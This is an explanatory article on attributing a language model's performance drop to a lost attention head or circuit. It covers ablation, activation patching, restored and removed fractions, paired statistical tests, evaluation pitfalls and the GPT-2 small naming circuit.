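# Attributing a drop in a language model's performance to a lost attention head or circuit

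## What it means to blame a lost attention head

Attributing a drop in a language model's performance to a lost attention head means showing that the model got worse at a task because one of its internal components stopped working as it had before. This is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computations. It typically arises when a researcher finds that a later saved version of a model does a task worse than an earlier one, and that an attention head which mattered for the task now looks different.

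Some drops follow fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on narrower material. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes how medical fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions but drastically cut its accuracy on mathematical reasoning. Other drops occur during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, even while the model improves on average. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed a model with 160 million parameters through early pretraining. Its prediction error on a fixed text sample fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, but for part of that time the model did worse than a coin toss on a simple exercise with names.

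A natural first experiment is to switch off the suspected head in the healthy version of the model and see whether performance falls. If it does, the healthy version relied on that head, but the experiment doesn't show what changed between that version and the degraded one.

### Heads, circuits and checkpoints

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds the result of its computation back to them. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at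 the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

A typical layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which works on each position separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

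A head does its work with four sets of weights. The query and key weights settle where it reads. They produce a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it may read from, and the match between query and key determines how much attention the head gives to each position. The value and output weights settle what the head copies from those positions and what it writes into the stream. In symbols, the output of a head at position i is

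output(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) · W_O · W_V · x(j)

where x(j) is the residual stream at position j, A(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and W_V and W_O are the value and output weights. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of where to read is separable from the choice of what to write. A head can therefore fail in two ways, by reading from the wrong place or by writing something unhelpful from the right one. It can also change its behaviour while its own weights stay exactly as they were, since everything it computes depends on what earlier layers have put into the stream.

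Heads rarely do a task alone. A circuit is a set of heads and other components, with their connections, that together carry out a task.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Developers often publish only the last one, which makes lost heads hard for outside researchers to study. Pythia, a family of open models built for research on training, is an exception and the source of much of the evidence on the subject. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models: one at the start, ten in the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps, or roughly every 2.1 billion tokens. They also published the order of the training data, so researchers can find exactly which data a model was trained on between two checkpoints.

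### The naming task

Researchers have studied these questions most closely on a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", which appears once in the prompt, and the likely wrong answer is "John", which appears twice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this task and found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that a name has occurred before, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

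The usual score on the task is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It is zero when the model rates the two names equally and negative when the model favours the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 percent of their examples. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

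Accuracy measures only how often the model prefers the right name. The logit difference also measures by how much, so it can detect a weakening that has not yet changed any answers, but it ignores every other word in the vocabulary. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model that Dahiya and Blondin studied was at its worst at step 2,000, when its average logit difference was -0.753 and it preferred the right name on only 31.7 percent of prompts. It gave the wrong name an average probability of 2.4 percent and the right one 1.2 percent, so neither was a likely continuation. By the end of training, the logit difference had reached 3.790.

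### Three claims in one

Call the checkpoint that does the task well the working checkpoint, or A, and the one that does it worse the failing checkpoint, or B. The statement "the model got worse because it lost this head" then contains three claims:

1. The head did the work in A.
2. The head had stopped doing it by B.
3. That change produced the drop in performance.

Each needs its own evidence. For the first, the standard tool is ablation, replacing a component's output with uninformative values, such as zeros or an average over other inputs, and seeing what changes. Ablation leaves the weights unchanged and lasts for a single run of the model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as removing a head "at test time".

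Dahiya and Blondin ablated head 9 in layer 8 of the fully trained Pythia model, a head that lowers the score of the repeated name. When they replaced its output with an average, the logit difference fell by 2.66, which is strong evidence that the trained model relied on the head. Ablation can also understate how much a component contributes to a task. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying within the same run.

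An ablation in A cannot support the second or third claim, however large its effect, because the experiment doesn't involve B. Suppose that ablating a head in A cuts the logit difference from 4 to 2, and that the logit difference in B is 1. The head might be intact in B, with the damage elsewhere, perhaps in an earlier layer that feeds it. The head might be lost but another head has taken over its role, in which case the drop has some other cause. Or losing the head might have caused the drop. The ablation in A would give the same result in all three cases.

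Evidence for the second claim has to come from B itself. A visible change in a head's weights is not enough, since weights can move a good deal without altering what the head does on the task. Dahiya and Blondin measured what their head did at both checkpoints. In the fully trained model, 93.4 percent of its attention from the last position of the prompt went to the second mention of the repeated name; at step 2,000 the figure was 0.9 percent. The direct effect of its output on that name's logit was -6.22 in the first case and -0.034 in the second. (Their failing checkpoint comes before the working one, so they caught a head that had yet to form and not one that had been and gone. The comparison between a checkpoint with the head's contribution and one without it has the same logic in either direction, though the training history differs.)

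The third claim is the hardest to establish, because a head and an ability can change together without one causing the other. Olsson and colleagues faced this problem with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Across dozens of models, these heads formed during the same short period of training in which the models became much better at using earlier context to predict later text. They called this evidence correlational, and suggested that models might learn at that point to combine layers in general, which could produce both the induction heads and other mechanisms behind the improvement. A shared cause is just as possible when a head and an ability decline together.

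Comparing the ablated working checkpoint with the real failing one is a quick way to test whether the lost head explains the failure. If the missing head were the only problem at step 2,000, the trained model should do about as badly without it. But the ablated model still preferred the right name on 78 percent of prompts, compared with 31.7 percent at step 2,000. Dahiya and Blondin traced part of this gap to other heads that were raising the repeated name's logit at step 2,000. Replacing those heads' outputs with average ones improved the logit difference by 0.804.

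### The restored fraction and the removed fraction

Testing the third claim calls for an experiment that involves both checkpoints. The most direct one moves the suspected component from one to the other and measures how much of the drop goes with it. Let M be the score on the task and c the component. Two fractions then describe the result:

restored fraction = [M(B with c from A) − M(B)] / [M(A) − M(B)]

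removed fraction = [M(A) − M(A with c from B)] / [M(A) − M(B)]

The denominator in both is the size of the drop. The restored fraction is the share of it that disappears when the failing checkpoint gets the working checkpoint's version of the component. The removed fraction is the share that appears when the working checkpoint gets the failing one's version. Here is an invented example with a single head:

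| Version of the model | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Working checkpoint A | 4.0 |
| Failing checkpoint B | 1.0 |
| B with the head from A | 2.5 |
| A with the head from B | 3.4 |

Putting the old head back recovers 1.5 of the 3.0 drop, a restored fraction of 50 percent. Giving A the newer head lowers A's performance by 0.6, a removed fraction of 20 percent. The two fractions measure different things, so neither can be called the share of the drop that the head caused. They often disagree when other heads can compensate for the suspected head or depend on it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the same distinction for experiments that swap internal activations between two prompts. Swapping in one direction tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and swapping in the other tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.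 They warn that the two tests are not symmetric.

Dahiya and Blondin's experiment gives a real restored fraction. They copied the query, key, value and output weights of their head from the end of training into the model at step 2,000 and left the rest of the model alone. The logit difference rose from -0.753 to 0.849, an increase of 1.602. At the end of training it was 3.790, so the gap between the checkpoints was 4.543, and the one head closed 35.3 percent of it. That is a large effect for one head out of 144, but other causes account for nearly two thirds of the gap.

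The removed fraction requires the head as it stood in the failing checkpoint. The earlier ablation put an average output into the trained model instead, so dividing its result by the same gap (2.66 / 4.543, or 59 percent) does not give the removed fraction. The difference matters most when a head has hardly changed. If its weights are identical in A and B, swapping them does nothing and both fractions are zero, as they should be for a head that was never damaged, but ablating the head in A could still severely reduce performance.

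"c from A" can mean the component's weights, as above, or the activations it produced. The choice matters because a head with unchanged weights can produce different activations in B if its inputs have changed. The fractions can fall below zero or exceed 100 percent, and the values for several heads need not add up to 100. Because they are ratios, a little noise in the scores can change them greatly when the drop itself is small. Researchers scale results in a similar way when they patch between prompts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), for instance, uses a "fractional logit difference decrease" on the naming task, with 0 percent meaning that the patch changed nothing.

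### Lost in training or switched off at test time

Switching off a head at test time removes it from a network whose other weights were trained with it present. When a head is lost during training, it usually fades over many updates that also adjust the rest of the network, so the other weights may have had thousands of steps to adapt by the time anyone examines the failing checkpoint.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, show that a head that looks weak in a finished model can learn the whole task if the other heads in its layer are missing from the start of training. They trained small two-layer transformers to label an image after seeing two labeled images, one of which was of the same class. The second layer had eight heads. When they kept only one of these active in the finished network, accuracy depended on how strong an induction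 head it had become, and the strongest reached 98 percent. They then retrained the network from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active throughout. Whichever head they chose, the network reached near-perfect performance, though somewhat later.

Weights can also adapt when the damage comes late. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes pruning important neurons from models fine-tuned to recognise names of people, places and the like, then retraining the models. They regained their performance within a few epochs (passes through the training data). Because the pruning removed neurons rather than heads, this is little evidence of how fast a lost head's role would move elsewhere. But work on heads also suggests that weights adapt. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) describes replacing sets of heads partway through training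 and continuing for 2,500 updates. The immediate harm from replacing one head did not necessarily predict the final results.

The restored and removed fractions have the same problem. Both are measured by swapping heads at test time. The restored fraction uses the old head in a network that has adapted to its absence, and the removed fraction uses the changed head in a network that has not adapted to the change. These swaps measure the two existing checkpoints, but they don't show how the model would have turned out if the head had survived training.

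The answers can differ, as Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, which studied a decline during pretraining. They scored models by how well their word-by-word predictions account for the time people take to read each word. This score rises early in training, peaks at about the point where specialised attention heads emerge, and then levels off or falls. They suspected the heads that had appeared, so they ablated heads one at a time to see whether the score would recover. The results were mixed across models, checkpoints and sets of reading data. When they instead discouraged the specialised heads from forming during pretraining, the decline eased. Their explanation is that the emergence of these heads changed the course of later learning, so that further training kept damaging the score, and ablating a head afterwards does not undo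 that training.

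## Checking that the drop is real and lies in the weights

The restored and removed fractions both divide by the size of the drop, so they mean nothing if the drop is a fluke or comes from a change in how someone ran the test. A researcher can rule out most such explanations without looking inside the model. It makes sense to check the arithmetic of the scores first, then the prompts and marking, then the software that runs the model. Checking other checkpoints and training runs takes more work and can come last.

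### Sampling error

Suppose that a model answers 72 percent of 1,000 questions correctly at the working checkpoint and 69 percent at the failing one. A different 1,000 questions would have given slightly different scores, and the standard error measures how much a score typically varies for that reason. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 1000 + 0.69 × 0.31 / 1000) ≈ 0.020

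The fall of 0.03 would then be about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good checkpoints would show a fall at least that large about 7 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence that the drop is real.

The two checkpoints' scores are correlated, because both answered the same questions and they tend to miss the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends comparing models question by question. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, of which 60 were answered correctly only by the working checkpoint and 30 only by the failing one. The other 910 questions contribute nothing to the difference. If the checkpoints were equally good, each of the 90 changed answers would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and losses minus gains would have a standard error of √90, or about 9.5. The actual difference is 30, or about 3.2 standard errors.

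The standard error of the drop grows with the number of changed answers. With 230 losses and 200 gains, accuracy would still fall by 3 points, but the fall would be only 1.4 standard errors. The researcher therefore needs the result for each question, not just two published accuracies, to judge a drop.

Statisticians call this paired comparison McNemar's test. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted it to detect damage from methods that make models more efficient. They take the share of changed answers that are losses (67 percent in the example above) and calculate the exact probability of a share at least that high if losses and gains were equally likely. That probability is about 0.001 in the example. On a suite of 25,282 questions, their method detected a fall of only 0.79 points in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct after they reduced the numerical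 precision of its attention computations.

Related questions can make a result look more certain than it is. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and the standard error tripled when Miller accounted for this. Prompts for the naming task have the same problem if a researcher generates them from a few templates. If the model's performance depends mainly on the template, a thousand prompts from 15 templates may give little more information than 15 independent observations.

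Selection can also produce a misleading drop. A researcher who tests thirty tasks and investigates the one that fell most will often find a large drop even when the model's ability hasn't changed. Kübler and colleagues account for this by simulating how large the worst drop among all the tasks would be by chance. A simpler remedy is to retest the task on new questions.

A plot of accuracy over training can also mislead. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a model's answers to fixed questions from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. A training curve uses the same questions at every checkpoint, so its fluctuations show only the first kind. Pairing results by question and averaging them over checkpoints together reduce both. When Wang compared two training runs on 500 programming problems, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors,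 and averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. The same approach works for a suspected drop, with several checkpoints averaged on each side of it.

### Prompts, marking and decoding

If both checkpoints receive identical prompts in identical software, a statistically reliable difference must come from the weights. But the model may still have the ability and only have changed how it responds to one form of the question.

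Small changes to a prompt can have large effects on accuracy. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that swapping one object phrase for another changed GPT-2 small's accuracy on the naming task by 85 percentage points. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing the separator between a prompt's worked examples could shift accuracy by 30 points. A researcher should therefore try several wordings at both checkpoints. If the drop appears with only one wording, the problem is narrower than a general failure at the task, and the search for a head should start from that narrower problem.

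Marking is a common source of false drops, because a program usually has to extract the answer from the model's text. Kübler and colleagues had to leave out a mathematics test for one model because, due to a parsing mismatch, even the undamaged version scored near zero. The quickest check is to read the responses whose marks changed from right to wrong. If many contain the right answer in an unexpected format, the fault is in the marking script or the model's formatting.

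Decoding settings control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, while higher temperatures allow more variety. Both checkpoints need the same settings, including the same limit on answer length. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, because this can change the average score and increase the variation between questions. Where the answer is a single token, he recommends reading its probability directly. In his worked example, this cuts the variance of the score by two thirds compared with marking one sampled answer per question.

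### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

In 2023 a change in how GPT-4 tended to answer led many people to believe that it had lost an ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the model's March and June versions. One test asked whether given numbers were prime and told the model to think step by step. The test initially used 500 numbers, all of them prime, and the share of correct answers fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

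Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the result depended on the choice of numbers. They tested both versions on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They thought neither version could do the task. The March version would list the factors it needed to check, then give an answer without checking them.

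Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, and the June version called almost every number composite. The March version did much better on this test than Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion would suggest, probably because the composites were easier. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even.

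The revised paper also shows that most of the fall came from the June version not following the instruction to reason step by step, which cut the average answer from 638 characters to about 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6 percent and the June version 51.0, a gap of less than 9 points, compared with 33 points when the instruction was included. The change was therefore more likely in whatever made the model write out its reasoning than in a prime-number circuit.

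Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the paper showed a change in behaviour but gave no evidence of a loss of capability. They argued that models acquire capabilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly affects whether they display them. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but fine-tuning can also damage capabilities, so each case needs its own test. One option is to give the failing checkpoint the first few steps of a solution and see whether it can finish. Using equal numbers of questions whose right answer is "yes" and "no", and counting each kind of error separately, also helps distinguish a habit of saying "no" from a loss of skill.

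### Faults in the software that runs the model

Even at temperature zero, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, which can change which token scores highest. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy varied with the type of processor, the number of processors and the number of requests handled together. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different outputs on identical hardware by switching between two 16-bit number formats. Two checkpoints being compared should therefore run at the same precision.

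Rounding alone rarely produces a consistent fall. When Kübler and colleagues reran a model or moved it to other hardware or software, between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but overall accuracy moved by less than 0.15 points. Bugs can produce much larger apparent drops. Compressing Llama-3.3 70B appeared to lower its score from 57 to 18 percent, but the team spot-checked the same compressed model in a different software library and found a much smaller drop, which pointed to a bug in the first library.

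Such faults also occur in commercial products. In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that ran the models. The first appeared on 5 August and sent 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. The second bug occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an answer to an English question. The third was in a compiler, which translates code for a particular chip, and could remove the most probable token from consideration.

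Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were noisy. The compiler bug was especially hard to diagnose because it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

The best protection is to run the working checkpoint again, on the same day and in the same software as the failing one, because an old score from a results file is not a safe baseline. If the working checkpoint now does worse than it used to, something other than the weights has changed. Comparing the working checkpoint with itself checks the test: if two runs of one model appear to differ significantly, the test is at fault. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this null test in its method.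 Running both checkpoints in a second software library can also expose a bug that affects only one of them. People who use a model through a company's servers usually can't do any of this, so they can't tell a change in weights from a change in serving.

### Choosing a measure

Accuracy doesn't change until a weakening changes some answers, and it can also exaggerate a small change. The table below gives three invented cases on the naming task. In each, every prompt has the same logit difference for simplicity. The middle column gives the probability of the right name if the model had to choose between the two names.

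| Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 1.0 | 98% to 73% | 100% to 100% |
| 0.2 to -0.2 | 55% to 45% | 100% to 0% |
| 1.0 to -2.0 | 73% to 12% | 100% to 0% |

Accuracy misses the first change and makes the second look as serious as the third. Accuracy usually changes more smoothly than this because real prompts differ, but a sudden fall is still poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The logit difference doesn't jump in this way, but a few extreme prompts can dominate its average, so it helps to look at the change on each prompt. The probability of the right answer is also useful, because both names can become less likely while the logit difference stays the same.

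Average loss, the model's average prediction error over all tokens in a sample of text, is too broad to confirm or rule out a drop on one task. If one token in 1,000 depends on the task and the loss on those tokens rises by 0.5, the overall average rises by only 0.0005, and a slight improvement on ordinary text will outweigh it. The Pythia model could therefore fall below chance on the naming task while its average loss improved. Compressing a model can cause similar damage that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, understates.

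On any measure, the working checkpoint has to do clearly better than guessing, because a fall from one chance-level score to another is not evidence that the model lost an ability. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found that all their models performed at chance on four of the eight standard tests they used.

### Dating the drop

We can only date a drop to the interval between two saved checkpoints. For most of Pythia's training, that interval is 1,000 steps. If a score is high at step 40,000 and low at step 41,000, the fall could have been abrupt or gradual. If a head also changed in that interval, we cannot tell from the checkpoints which change came first. We would also miss a brief fall and recovery between two checkpoints.

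Researchers often test fewer checkpoints than they have. To save computation, van der Wal and colleagues tested only every 10,000 steps or so after the early part of training, although checkpoints existed every 1,000. To date the drop more precisely, researchers can test the checkpoint halfway between the last good score and the first bad one, then repeat. Six such tests narrow an interval of 64,000 steps to 1,000, provided that the score fell once and stayed down. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints makes the date less precise, since five consecutive Pythia checkpoints span 4,000 steps. A date finer than the checkpoint spacing requires rerunning that stretch of training and saving more often.

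### Repeating the training run

A drop in a single training run may be an accident of that run. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting weights and the shuffled order of its training data. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, changing only the seed. With the original runs, this gives ten runs per size, including the size that Dahiya and Blondin studied.

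They found drops of both kinds. At every size except the largest, accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and it fell most in the smallest models. A fall that recurs across seeds comes from the training recipe or the model's size. The team linked the fall to earlier work on saturation, which doesn't involve a lost head but occurs when a small model's internal vectors have too few dimensions for the predictions it needs to make.

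At 410 million parameters, by contrast, two of the ten runs had sudden drops in performance and spikes in training loss. The other eight were stable, so the drops were specific to those two runs. Statistics of their weights, such as average size and spread, had begun to diverge from those of the other runs long before the scores fell. Training can therefore go wrong long before performance drops.

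Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the data order, so the comparison cannot show which one caused an accident. The stable runs are still useful as controls. If the suspected head also weakens in them but their performance holds up, its weakening alone is probably not enough to cause the drop. Heads have to be matched across runs by what they do, because a head with the same layer and index may do something else in another run.

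## Finding the heads that did the work in the earlier checkpoint

After confirming the drop, the researcher should find out which heads the working checkpoint relied on for the task before examining the failing checkpoint. Starting with a search for heads that changed between the two will turn up many, and most of them may have nothing to do with the task.

The usual procedure is to build pairs of prompts, score every head on them, choose a set of heads, and test that set on new prompts. There are several ways to do each step, and they can lead to different heads.

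### Prompt pairs

To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model has to recognise English, expect a name, and work out which name. Researchers isolate the last step, which is the task being studied, by comparing two prompts that require different names but are otherwise alike. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the right answer but keeps the length, the grammar and both candidate names. A head that raises the score of every name does the same on both prompts, so swapping its output between them has no effect.

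The heads you find depend partly on which words you change. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this on the naming task in GPT-2 small. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average for all heads. When they changed only the second mention of the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three Name Mover Heads. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, almost every version of the method detected all three. They recommend trying several changes, since each traces different information through the model.

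Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that represent its words. This needs no matching prompt, but it can put the model into a state that no real text produces. Zhang and Nanda found that the Name Mover Heads gave 58 percent of their attention to the right name on normal prompts. With noise on the repeated name, they gave 26 percent to one name and 21 percent to the other. The noise also made one early head that helps with the task appear to harm it. Replacing a word with another real word avoids this problem.

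### Ways to ablate a head

The simplest ablation sets a head's output to zero. But later layers may rely on the head's average output, so zeroing it can do damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes the information that varies between the prompts while keeping what they share.

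The choice of prompts to average over therefore matters. One name always appears twice in the naming task, so an average over naming prompts would still carry the information that a name had been repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They took a separate average for each sentence template, which preserved the grammatical information.

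Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, chosen at random. The head really produces this output, but it can give later layers wrong information. If a head normally passes on "Mary" and now passes on "Alice", later layers lose the right name and also receive a wrong one.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Only deletion measures how much the model needed the head's information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the fixed output that does the least damage:

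a* = the value of a that minimises E_x [ D( model(x), model(x) with the head's output set to a ) ]

x is a prompt from the task, E_x is the average over such prompts, and D measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original's. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than a*, because a random replacement does the average damage of the values it might take, and none of those does less than a*. Any damage such a replacement does beyond that of a* must come from spoofing.

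For the median component of GPT-2 small on the naming task, optimal ablation did 33 percent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 percent as much as resample ablation and 11 percent as much as zero ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage the three older methods measured came from the replacement value.

The choice of ablation also changes the ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matching prompt with different names. A rank correlation of 1 would mean two methods put the components in the same order.

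| Ablation | What replaces the output | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 0.590 |
| Mean | The average over task prompts | 0.825 |
| Resample | The output on a random task prompt | 0.828 |
| Optimal | The fixed value that does least damage | 0.907 |

Counterfactual ablation is imperfect, and Li and Janson argue that their own method may be better. But their measure of damage counts any change in the model's predictions, for better or worse, so it can't distinguish a head that helps with the task from one that hinders it. A researcher trying to explain a drop in performance needs that distinction, so they should also record how each ablation changes the logit difference.

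### Patching and direct contribution

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on both prompts in a pair, then repeats one run with a single head's output copied from the other. Copying from the altered prompt's run into the original's tests whether the head is necessary, and copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a simple example to show why researchers should try both corrupting and restoring heads. If the model needs two heads to work together, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. A researcher who only ablates heads will therefore miss those that have substitutes.

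A restored head can also get credit for work that other heads did, because its output from the original prompt already reflects what earlier layers computed. Restoring a late head may therefore be enough to recover the answer even if the model also needed several earlier heads.

Ablation and ordinary patching both measure a head's total effect, including everything it causes later heads to do. Path patching measures the effect through a chosen route. The researcher replaces the head's output in the input to one particular component and leaves it unchanged for components off that route. This can show, for example, whether a head affects the logits directly or only by changing where another head attends.

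Direct contribution requires no intervention. Because the logits are close to a linear function of the residual stream, which is a running sum, the logit difference splits into one term for each component. For head h, the term is

d(h) = o(h) · (u_Mary − u_John)

where o(h) is what the head writes at the last position, and u_Mary and u_John are the vectors that the model uses to compute the two names' logits. (A normalisation step just before the logits rescales the stream, and the calculation has to allow for that.) A single run gives a value for every head. But a head that works entirely through other heads will have a direct contribution near zero, even if the task is impossible without it.

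### The naming circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards from the output. They first patched the path from each head to the logits, using activations from the three-name prompts. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

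The first three heads, called Name Mover Heads, attended mostly to the correct name. The team passed names through the heads' value and output weights to see what the heads would write. The input name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

The next problem was why they attend to "Mary" and not "John". To find out, the team patched the paths from earlier heads to the Name Movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. With those paths patched, the Name Movers paid more attention to "John". Repeating the process led to still earlier heads that detect the repetition. The seven classes in the finished circuit are:

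| Class | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate Token Heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction Heads | Signal the same repetition, using what the Previous Token Heads copied |
| S-Inhibition Heads | Carry the signal to the last position and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
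| Name Mover Heads | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | Take over the copying when the Name Movers are ablated |

The signal that passes between these heads mostly carries the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with outputs from sentences in which the position signal was different. This produced at least 88 percent of the drop in logit difference that they saw when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. Using sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8 percent of that drop.

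This example shows why a single method is not enough. Measuring direct contribution would identify the Name Movers but miss the Duplicate Token Heads, which act through other heads. Ablation alone would make the Name Movers, the most visible part of the circuit, look almost useless because the backup heads hide their loss.

The circuit also doesn't fully explain how GPT-2 small does the task. The team left all the feed-forward blocks running. The model still did well when they ablated any single block after the first, but it couldn't do the task when they ablated all of them together. So if a later checkpoint fails at the naming task, the fault may be in a part of the model outside the circuit.

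### Choosing the set and testing it on new prompts

After scoring the heads, the researcher has to choose a cutoff. Heads selected by a rule such as "two standard deviations from the average" always need a further test, because about seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would pass even if their scores were only normally distributed noise. The highest scores also tend to be too high, just as the worst of many task scores can exaggerate a drop.

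The remedy is to finalize the list of heads and then measure their effect on prompts that weren't used to choose them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) do this well in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, dividing each set of 1,500 examples into 1,050 for finding a circuit, 225 for setting the cutoff and 225 for the final test. For the naming task, it would be wise to hold back whole sentence templates as well as names, since a head might matter only for one sentence structure.

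The researcher should also write down the type of ablation, the prompts it draws on, the performance measure and the expected direction of each head's effect. Otherwise, they could easily change one of these later, when a different choice would give a neater explanation of the failing checkpoint.

Whether patching detects a head can depend on the measure used. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the average probability of the right name on the altered prompts was only 0.03, so patching in a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. The cutoff for detection was a fall of about 0.027. Head 11.10, one of the two Negative Name Movers, lowered the probability by 0.022 and went undetected. Patching did detect it when the effect was measured by logit difference, which has no lower limit.

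The logit difference can be misleading when the altered prompt makes the model favour the wrong name. Any patch that damages the model in general will weaken this preference, which looks like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two names' scores separately.

They also recommend different prompts for the search and the final test. During the search, narrow changes to a prompt, such as swapping one name, help researchers work out what each head does. The final test needs prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, with many components patched at once.

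### What a faithfulness score means

The standard final test keeps the circuit and ablates everything outside it that the study covers. If F is the average logit difference, then

faithfulness = F(circuit) / F(model)

For GPT-2 small, F(model) is 3.56. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 26-head circuit intact, with the feed-forward blocks still running, F was 3.10, or 87 percent of the full model's value.

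A ratio near 1 means the circuit is enough to do the task under that ablation, but the model may have other ways of doing it. If a model had two identical circuits in parallel, either could score 1 without the other. A researcher who had found only one of them might see it disappear in a later checkpoint and wrongly expect performance to collapse.

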